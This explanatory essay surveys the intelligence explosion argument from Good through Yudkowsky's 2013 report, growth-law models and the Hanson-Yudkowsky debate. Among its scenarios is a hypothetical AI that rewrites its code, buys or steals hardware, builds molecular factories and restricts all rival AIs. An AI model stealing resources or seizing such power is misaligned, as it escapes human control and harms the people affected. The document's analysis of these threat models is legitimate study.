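# Returns on Cognitive Reinvestment: The Intelligence Explosion Argument Since 2013

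## What did the 2013 report ask about the intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, and those design better ones again, until the results far exceed human intelligence. The name comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how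 to control it. Many later quotations omit that condition, though Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Parts of the idea are older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on dangerous AI, quotes a version from Good in 1959 and a similar idea from the mathematician John von Neumann in 1949. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, but that machines above it could build more complex ones, in a process that could become explosive.

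"Unquestionably" seems too strong for a conclusion drawn from Good's premises. Even if a clever enough machine can design a better one, the new machine could be only slightly better, and each later improvement could be smaller than the one before. The machines' intelligence could then level off not far above where it started.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can "take over the world", and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The two debated again in person in 2011 and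 still did not agree. Yudkowsky then wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In *New report*, the post announcing it, he called it the "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate.

### A question about returns

The report turned Good's argument into a quantitative question. Suppose an AI, or a population of AIs, uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and so becomes better at thinking. It can then use its improved thinking to do the same again. Yudkowsky called the gains from this loop the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The open problem was whether these returns can be sustained or, in the words of the announcement, "does this process die out or blow up?"

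Yudkowsky set several other disputes aside. He referred readers elsewhere for replies to critics who hold that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle, for instance because of Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems. He also left out what an AI would want, and whether governments might monitor and stop it. He complained that people tend to use each of these issues to avoid examining the others. Someone says that an explosion doesn't matter because monitoring will prevent it, then that failed monitoring doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible, and neither claim is fully examined. So he asked how fast a rational agent could improve if it tried to improve as fast as possible, facing only the obstacles already present in today's world. If even that agent would be slow, nobody would need to design an AI that prefers to go slowly. The answer would be something like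 a speed limit, and a forecast would have to put the omitted factors back.

The nearest earlier statement of the problem is in *The Singularity*, where the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke Good's reasoning into numbered premises. He found that the crucial premise was a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine that is more intelligent than its maker by some ratio can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, and so on. With a ratio of 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase might yield only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%.

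Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still found the thesis fairly plausible. His main reason was that small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, for example, while the average person designs nothing important. This argument is weaker than it looks because the thesis is about how much greater ability helps in creating still more ability. The example shows that greater ability can lead to much better inventions, but Turing did not design anything more intelligent than himself.

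The AI researcher Drew McDermott later raised the same issue, objecting that a series of ever-smaller increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum increase at every generation, so the objection doesn't apply to the argument as stated. McDermott would have to deny that each machine can achieve that increase. Chalmers's reply is logically correct, but it doesn't settle whether each machine could in fact do so.

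### Smarter minds versus a faster economy

Growth theory already had many models of explosive growth, but Yudkowsky insisted that they answered a different question. He cited *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2010), which found nine distinct meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including accelerating technological change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, and Good's intelligence explosion. Many of the models Sandberg reviewed produced radical growth from even slightly increasing returns. Yet he reported a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur", and called this perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the field. It is hard because a model seems to need either an understanding of superhuman minds in general or some way to bound their abilities and growth rates.

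In 1998 Hanson modelled an economy that speeds up drastically even though nothing in it is smarter than a person. Machines in the model can substitute for skilled human workers. Owners can manufacture these machines to meet demand, whereas humans have to grow up, and the economy ends up doubling in months. An older model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg also reviews, goes further and reaches infinite growth in a finite time. Machine researchers join human ones, the larger community makes computing get cheaper faster, and cheaper computing buys more machine researchers. On Sandberg's figures this takes between five and 22 years, depending on spending. Here too, the equations include the number of researchers but not how capable each one is.

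An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires the minds themselves to improve, and Sandberg doubted that historical growth data could support or refute one. Yudkowsky was more hopeful that history could rule out some possibilities, which is why much of the later argument concerns fossils, chess programs and chip factories.

### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky introduced the idea of a process that feeds on its own output with the example of the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team achieved it on 2 December 1942 in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, with a large pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in the next round. The reaction dies away if k is below one and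 grows exponentially if k is above one.

Adding uranium raised k, because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held k down. As the team drew out a rod six inches at a time, the neutron level rose and then settled after each step. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until he had the reaction shut down 28 minutes later. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, puts the output at only about half a watt.

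For this pile k was 1.0006, a figure the Nuclear Museum also gives. It doubled slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission are "delayed", meaning they are released later, when short-lived fission products break down. The rest, the "prompt" neutrons, are released at once. Counting only prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction would have faded without the delayed neutrons and could grow only as fast as they arrived. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second.

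At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in either case, and only the length of a round differs. The 28-minute run had time for 14 doublings, which is about 16,000-fold growth. With prompt neutrons, the same growth would have taken 1.4 seconds.

So both the return per round and the time per round matter. An AI system that must wait for a new chip factory before it can improve resembles the pile running on delayed neutrons, while one that gains by rewriting its own software can reinvest almost at once. Fermi understood what the atoms were doing, but someone who kept adding bricks and extrapolated only from the neutron graph would have had no warning that the timescale of growth was about to drop from minutes to fractions of a second. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands the space of possible thinking algorithms as Fermi understood uranium, and he hoped only for a rough answer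 to whether self-improving AI could pass the critical point, or pass it by a wide margin.

Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile only as a simple process to start from. "No argument by analogy is intended," he wrote in a footnote, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. A rational agent also looks for ways around whatever limits its returns, whereas the pile's bricks do not push the control rod back out. He therefore considered the problem closer to economics than to physics, and put "microeconomics", the study of agents trying to get the most from their investments, in his title.

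### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky then set out three positions, each with an argument and a story of how events might go.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. The argument is that for most interesting problems in computer science, each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, because the space of possible solutions is vast and the easy ones are found first. An AI that spends effort on improving itself would get back only about the logarithm of that effort, and reinvesting that gain would add almost nothing. In the accompanying story, people can build an AI as able as von Neumann, but it isn't worth the money. The easy discoveries have already been made, and a million such machines achieve only logarithmically more than one. Chip-making stalls because faster chips accomplish little more than the previous ones, and life goes on much as before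 for centuries. Yudkowsky named no one who holds this view, but McDermott's objection to Chalmers comes close to it.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above one. The world economy is already full of clever agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without collapsing or running away. On this view, there is no reason to expect a change from carbon to silicon to alter that pattern. A single AI would also contribute little compared with more than seven billion people, so progress in AI would come mainly from the world economy as a whole. Growth would speed up gradually as machine labour got cheaper, perhaps to a doubling time between a month and a year, and people would have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed this rough view to Hanson, whose actual objections went well beyond it, and added that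 Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair representation.

Yudkowsky defended the third position, the "intelligence explosion" proper, in which the prompt k is significantly above one. He gave two reasons. First, hominid evolution did not need exponentially more time for each substantial gain in mental ability. For example, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and returned to it later.) Second, humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could make such improvements to itself, so its growth curve should lie sharply above the human one. In his scenario, the first AI with sustainable returns rewrites its code,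 or buys or steals far more hardware. By the time those gains run out, it can predict how proteins fold, and it orders custom proteins by email to build molecular factories and then much faster processors. People in the debate called this a "hard takeoff".

Yudkowsky says that the three labels are points on a spectrum that compresses several dimensions. Combustion differs from explosion in the size of the return, the delay before reinvestment, and whether the improvement happens inside one AI project or across the whole economy. Someone could accept large returns and still expect a gradual transition because chip factories take years to build, or accept short delays and expect many projects to advance together. The last step of the third story, from a clever program to molecular factories, is a further claim about technology that does not follow from any value of k.

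### Leaving intelligence loosely defined

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered games towards winning positions. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from bees, beavers and Deep Blue, because people can study both a beehive and a beaver dam and then design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineers from natural selection, which also produces designs of every kind but far more slowly.

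The 2013 report identifies intelligence by example instead of building its question on a precise definition. It compares this to early scientists asking why fire is hot. If they defined fire as "the release of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, they would build a false theory into the question. It is wiser to point at the bright hot stuff coming off the sticks. Similarly, intelligence could be "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", which plays chess, prices bonds and works out gravity. The report treats self-improvement just as broadly, including an AI that rewrites its code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers.

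Yudkowsky worried that a tight definition could settle the argument by itself. One proposal of the time equated self-improvement with a rise in the Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a system) of an isolated system. Under that definition, self-improvement provably grows only as the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky accepted the proof but denied its relevance, since a machine does not have to be isolated or grow more complex in this sense to invent powerful technology.

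That seems right, but loose definitions cause a problem in an inquiry about returns. Chalmers had pointed out that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Ability that doubles with every generation grows exponentially on the original scale but linearly on a logarithmic one. Yudkowsky suggested working with forms of growth that relate more directly to things people can observe, and treated the choice of definitions as part of the problem.

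## When do reinvested gains fizzle out, and when do they run away?

In Yudkowsky's formula for the fizzle scenario, an AI's first return on an amount of thinking, w, is log(w). The next is log(w + log(w)), the one after that is log(w + log(w + log(w))), and the sequence converges very quickly.

If w = 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first return is 6.9078. Adding that to the 1,000 gives 1,006.9078, whose logarithm is 6.9146, and a third round raises the return by only 0.000007. The slope of the logarithm at 1,000 is 0.001, so each extra unit of input yields about a thousandth of a unit of output, which makes k about 0.001 in the Chicago pile analogy.

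This result depends on both the logarithm and the assumption that each round starts again from the same 1,000, with only the latest gain added. That would mean the AI discards its last improvement whenever it makes a new one, but improvements to software usually last. If gains accumulate, w rises by log(w) every round, or dw/dt = log(w), and there is no ceiling. Starting from 1,000, w reaches 2,000 after about 137 rounds and 4,000 after another 251. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, though, from 0.69% per round at 1,000 to 0.0014% at a million.

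So logarithmic returns rule out a runaway in both versions, but progress stops only if the gains don't build up. Even the slowing version could look fast to a person. If a round lasted one second, w would grow a thousandfold in under 22 hours.

### Moore's Law folded in on itself

Yudkowsky also described the opposite extreme, in which the researchers who make computers faster run on those computers themselves. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, and people often extend it to computing speed, with a doubling time of about 18 months. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first doubling would take 18 months. The researchers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take 9 months and the third 4.5. Because each doubling would take half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 36 months, after which computers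 would be infinitely fast.

If y is the thinking time the researchers have accumulated, computer speed is e^y. The researchers run on those computers, so they accumulate thinking time at the same rate, which gives the differential equation dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −log(c − t), where the constant c depends on the starting point, so computer speed is 1/(c − t). The speed is 10 when a tenth of a time unit remains before c and 1,000 when a thousandth remains. At t = c, the formula divides by zero.

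With the same 18-month trend, the equation reaches infinity after about 26 months, ten months sooner than the sum, because researchers benefit from each small gain in computer speed immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

Yudkowsky called this the "fully naive" argument. He did not trust its numbers, since real chips would run into physical limits and the curve might never have this shape. He also thought the scenario unimportant in practice, because he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster thinking. He pointed out that humans did not come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons. He kept the qualitative prediction that chips should improve faster once the researchers' speed depends on chips.

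The argument is older than the 2013 report. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to Solomonoff's 1985 work, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if computer speed doesn't grow exponentially from generation to generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the waiting times shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and their sum is finite. If it is only n times as fast, the waiting times still shrink, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, but their sum grows without limit.

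Ord adds that Moore's Law has needed more and more labor and capital to keep going. The naive argument has a serious gap because it leaves this out. If doubling speeds every 18 months took a growing workforce, a workforce of constant size that thinks faster might not keep up the trend.

### The growth law

Economists have an equation that allows for both a growing workforce and a growing difficulty. It goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones. If A is the level of a technology and L is the amount of research labor, then, leaving out a constant,

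dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how progress responds to extra labor. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises.

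*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems could enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. In the simplest model, A is the efficiency of AI software and the stock of chips stays constant. When an AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many, so the research workforce, L, grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

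Whether reinvested gains fizzle out or run away therefore depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β exceeds one. The ratio is roughly the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) explains that if r is above one, a doubling of research effort produces more than enough progress to bring about the next doubling. If r is below one, each round of progress produces less than the next round requires.

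Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before if r = 1.2, and 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long if r = 0.8.

| Months needed for | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 5th doubling | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 10th doubling | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |
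| First ten together (about 1,000-fold) | 242 | 120 | 70 |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times form a shrinking series like the one for Moore's Law, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months. At r = 0.8, technology still improves without limit, but the tenth doubling takes about 42 months. The early stages look similar, with the first two doublings taking 22 months at r = 1.2 and 26 months at r = 0.8. This similarity is a problem because published estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

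Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, since β is one in each. Evidence that research is getting harder therefore doesn't refute an intelligence explosion unless it shows that the difficulty is growing faster than the workforce can compensate for.

The ratio r also doesn't determine the timing. With β = 1, r = 1.2 requires λ = 1.2, so doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Jones's model rules this out by capping λ at one. Values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 stay within the cap and give the same r, but each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the series ends after about 179 months, nearly twice as late as with β = 1.

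*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as arriving at random moments instead of in a smooth flow. In this model the threshold stays at r = 1, but the explosion has a range of possible dates instead of a single one. As the explosion gets closer, the uncertainty about the time remaining does not shrink relative to that time.

Ord's more basic reservation is that, if A measures efficiency, the model describes more and more copies of an equally able researcher. He calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Sandberg noticed that nothing gets smarter in the older models, and the same is true of much of the recent work.

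### Acceleration that stops

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The equation must have stopped applying by the date at which A would become infinite, so the important question is how far A grows before then.

Reinvested gains can fizzle out early because λ and β may not stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than with others. Suppose that training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can reduce the amount needed for only one of them. Progress on that process might accelerate dramatically, but even if it no longer needed any computing power, the total would only halve. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that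 already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

The time each round of training and testing takes also limits acceleration. In the example with r = 1.2, if each round doubles A and takes at least three months, the eleventh doubling reaches that minimum. By then A has grown about a thousandfold, and from then on it doubles every three months, four times as fast as at the start but without accelerating further. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, since some steps in developing AI take months or years and can't be shortened indefinitely. Li and colleagues prove that in their models with a fixed delay, A can't reach infinity in finite time, however short the delay.

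This is why "increasing returns" and "explosion" are different claims. Increasing returns means that a 1% rise in A speeds up further progress by more than 1%. That can hold for a while and still produce a total gain of only a factor of two, as in the training example. Growth can also be explosive in any ordinary sense without ever reaching infinity. If A starts at 1 and gains A² each year, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which would surely count as an explosion in Good's sense.

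Writers also differ on what counts as an explosion, so two people could accept the same growth curve and disagree about whether it shows one. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the weaker condition self-sustaining acceleration. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) applies the word to ordinary exponential growth, which is only the borderline case r = 1.

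The choice of scale, which worried Chalmers, matters less for the strictest definition because, as Ord points out, if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a simpler equation: the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Katja Grace describes the equation as true by definition. The argument therefore has to rest on claims about how optimization power and recalcitrance change.

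Bostrom expected optimization power to rise, first because human-level AI would attract money and talent, and then because the AI would do more of the work of improving itself. At a point he called the "crossover", the system's own efforts become the main source of its improvement. He also thought recalcitrance might be low. For example, one missing insight could make everything else work, a project could buy far more hardware, or an AI could quickly read the whole internet. He concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years.

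Grace was not convinced, and her main doubt was about reaching the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work. Its next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback is tiny. The assumption that research labor grows in proportion to A fails here, because it holds only once AI does nearly all the research. A comment under her post also objects that developers would probably use cheap hardware and the internet's text on the way to human-level AI, so these would not be left as easy gains afterwards. Developers have done this with text at least, training language models on much of the web from the start.

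After the crossover, the system's own intelligence, I, supplies the optimization power, so the equation becomes dI/dt = I/R, up to a constant factor. Benjamin Hoffman worked through the possibilities in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. If recalcitrance R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls as 1/I, the rate of improvement is I² and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If R rises more slowly than I, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. In the growth law, falling recalcitrance corresponds to r above one and rising recalcitrance to r below one.

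Bostrom gave Moore's Law as an example of how recalcitrance might fall. If a team of fixed size and budget doubles a system's capacity at regular intervals, it adds more capacity each year for the same effort. Hoffman doubted that chip-making fits this description, because the industry has put increasing resources into it. He also cited a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries whose costs fell exponentially. In a variety of these industries, production doubled faster than costs halved, which suggests that growing effort drove the progress. Hoffman called the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous.

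He gave two reasons why recalcitrance might rise. Returns often diminish as people put more work into optimizing a system. High intelligence might also require high complexity, so anyone trying to improve a smarter system, including the system itself, would need more intelligence to understand it first.

Benthall made the same point but overstated it by complaining that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Grace's summary lists several places where Bostrom expects it, such as better diets and, eventually, software copies of human brains. Benthall's analysis of one skill, prediction, is more useful. A system can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. It cannot improve its initial assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the outside world to get better data. Benthall concluded that an AI could not improve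 enough by rewriting its own software to cause an explosion. His argument establishes that such improvement has limits, but he does not estimate how far above human ability they lie. An explosion in Good's sense requires only that they be high enough for AI to far surpass people.

Hoffman also questioned whether an AI would mainly improve itself, since it could instead earn money and buy hardware. In his toy model, intelligence is the logarithm of the product of software and hardware, and the AI does best by dividing its effort equally between writing better software and earning money for hardware. If the two inputs start equal and take the same effort to increase, the amount of each, w, grows according to dw/dt = log(w), the slowing version of the fizzle. With more generous assumptions, the same model gives exponential growth or a singularity. Either way, if an AI gains more from trade than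 from working on itself, its progress would depend on that of the wider economy.

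## Why did Hanson and Yudkowsky read the same history differently?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether an AI would pull ahead on its own or grow along with the economy around it. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments in history would match its impact. Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky's volume, traces the major disagreement to the probability that a single AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this probability below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

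### Extrapolating trends or modelling causes

Hanson relied on the outside view, a term from psychology for forecasting from how similar cases turned out, without modelling the details of the present one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they remember when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips to the shops, because picturing the details makes their estimates more optimistic.

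Hanson applied the method to the whole of history and saw steady growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He inferred that another jump would be well overdue within a century, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. This forecast is bold, but it involves no theory of how minds work. Hanson thought it "way too easy" to invent new theories and abstractions, and wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones.

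Yudkowsky answered with an argument from economics, the Lucas critique. The Phillips curve showed lower unemployment accompanying higher inflation, so a government could apparently reduce unemployment by tolerating inflation. But economists had observed the curve while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped doing so to push unemployment down further, employers and workers began to expect inflation and plan for it, and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that anyone predicting the effect of a new policy should start from the trend's microfoundations, the things the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

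Yudkowsky thought that Moore's Law could break in the same way, because it describes what engineers with ordinary human brains have achieved. In 2001 he raised this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed a $1,000 computer equalling one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked whether the trend would stay the same once minds with a billion times as much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, though he added that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and might have changed his mind since.

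Yudkowsky's explanation was that better chips have an underlying difficulty curve, and that Moore's Law reflects how fast human engineers have moved along it. Minds running a million times faster than ours could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so he thought it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

But nobody has measured the difficulty curve for improving chips. Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to deliver the growth that the industry expected. Moore's Law could then look smooth even if the difficulty curve was very uneven, and he did not know how to check this from published data. He still thought it would be an odd coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research.

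Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who uses the outside view picks a different set of past cases, or reference class. Kurzweil compared the coming change to Moore's Law, and Hanson compared it to farming and industry. One participant in an online discussion put it among "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky could judge proposed causes by their simplicity and their fit with the evidence, but he knew of no way to settle a dispute between two reference classes. He accepted that the outside view works well for this year's Christmas shopping, which closely resembles last year's, but he expected it to do worse on something that differs from all the past cases more than they differ from one another.

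Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave "a great deal of room for things to go wrong", but he denied that this made reference classes a good alternative. He also noticed that his objection to Hanson's precise doubling times came close to "I don't know, so you can't know either", a kind of argument he called automatically suspect.

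Hanson replied in February 2013, in a post reprinted in his and Yudkowsky's volume. He denied believing in one true analogy. He said the past transitions gave him only a weak starting estimate, and that the categories for judging a new case should come mostly from research on economic growth, because economists had already tried them on real problems. Over the last few million years, he wrote, dozens of factors had come and gone, yet growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. He saw an AI's ability to redesign its own mind as one more factor, unlikely to cause a fourth jump without a special reason to expect one.

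That argument depends on what counts as a factor. The odds are poor if self-redesign belongs with cheaper transport and better record-keeping, but much better if it belongs with the appearance of human brains. The history of growth doesn't show which grouping is right. Yudkowsky's position also has a weakness, because the Lucas critique is a reason to distrust an old curve but doesn't provide a new one. He claimed to know only the direction, which he described as "way up".

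### More minds or better ones

The machine workers in Hanson's standard picture of the future were "ems", software emulations of scanned human brains, which their owners could copy almost at once. To Yudkowsky, this missed nearly everything interesting. The same computing power could also run faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones, and he ranked the returns informally as

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

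Yudkowsky placed speed above quantity because many discoveries have to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. A fast processor can also do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always true. Yudkowsky noted that Intel had not doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, though it could have afforded to. Carl Shulman, who had contributed posts to the original debate, suggested another possible reason, that Intel might be waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

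Yudkowsky's argument about size again came from computing. If someone splits a processor into ten parts with slow connections between them, the parts can never do better than the original and often do much worse. He guessed that replacing a group of researchers with ten times as many, each with a brain one-fifth the size, would probably bring no net gain, even though total brain volume would double. He admitted that this guess involved "considerable handwaving". He ranked quality highest because no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual output.

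Yudkowsky's most vivid evidence was a chess game. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have. Kasparov said he had never worked so hard in his life, but he won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimated that Kasparov had about 10^14 synapses and the team had about 10^18 in total.

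The game is weak evidence for the ranking. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during play, while the team could not see his thinking, and wrote that this weakened the evidence "substantially". Many of the voters were also amateurs. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could have copied the best player's skill to everyone else, but the same is true of ems, since an employer would copy its best worker rather than a random sample of the public. The game does illustrate a problem that copying doesn't solve. Separate minds have to pass ideas to one another through speech or some other narrow channel, and each has to reconstruct what the others meant.

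Thinking faster also has limits, since faster-thinking astronomers would mostly spend longer waiting for the telescope. Yudkowsky accepted that slow instruments could hold back an AI, as delayed neutrons held back the Chicago pile. But he thought most research was not limited mainly by its instruments, because most laboratories close overnight. If instruments were the main constraint, their owners would run them around the clock, as physicists do with particle accelerators. That is good evidence about laboratories with human researchers, but instruments could quickly become the constraint once thinking became much faster.

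After reading a draft, Hanson objected to the claim that he had dismissed all these factors. He told Yudkowsky that leaving them out of a formal model "doesn't mean I think such effects are so small as to be negligible". Yudkowsky agreed that every model leaves out something important, but argued that Hanson's omissions all pushed the forecast towards growth that was too slow.

Yudkowsky was not entirely fair to Hanson on one point. According to Sotala's summary, Hanson's model allowed for machine workers that could be sped up as well as copied. Economists often combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think into a single quantity of labor. That quantity can include faster minds, but it hides the difference Yudkowsky cared about, between a hundred people working for a year and one person working for a hundred years.

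### One project or the whole economy

Even if the returns are high, they could go to everyone or to a single project. Yudkowsky approached this question through a puzzle about countries. If knowledge helps to create more knowledge, the most advanced nation should keep moving further ahead, yet China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%. He answered that knowledge crosses borders, so China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees had no such help, because the genetic changes that improved human brains never reached them. He then described two extreme scenarios for AI.

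| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | A few, which keep much of their research secret | A great many |
| Trade in improvements | AIs differ too much to use one another's code | AIs are similar, and selling an innovation pays better than hiding it |
| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own changes to itself | The rest of the AI economy and published research |
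| Projects that fall behind | A seven-day lag grows into a technological gulf | They catch up cheaply on existing knowledge |
| Result | One AI can restrict all the others | Much trade and no global coordination |

Even in the global scenario, biological humans could miss out on the gains because their brains can't install a new algorithm, much as a poor country can be left behind if it lets in no foreign investment.

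Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he thought that large enough returns would outweigh every other factor. He gave the deliberately absurd example of a trick that gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, however many projects there were. But chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code openly, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, persuaded him that the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

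Hanson drew the opposite lesson from history. He thought each transition had favored its pioneers less than the one before, because people had become better at sharing information. Sotala's summary gives his figures. Where farming spread into Europe, Africa and Bali, the invading farmers supplied only about 20% to 50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm in time to survive. Western Europe, which industrialized first, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that their descendants make up more than half of the people alive today, which would be less than a threefold gain. These figures count only descendants, however, and Hanson acknowledged that Europe had gained more in wealth.

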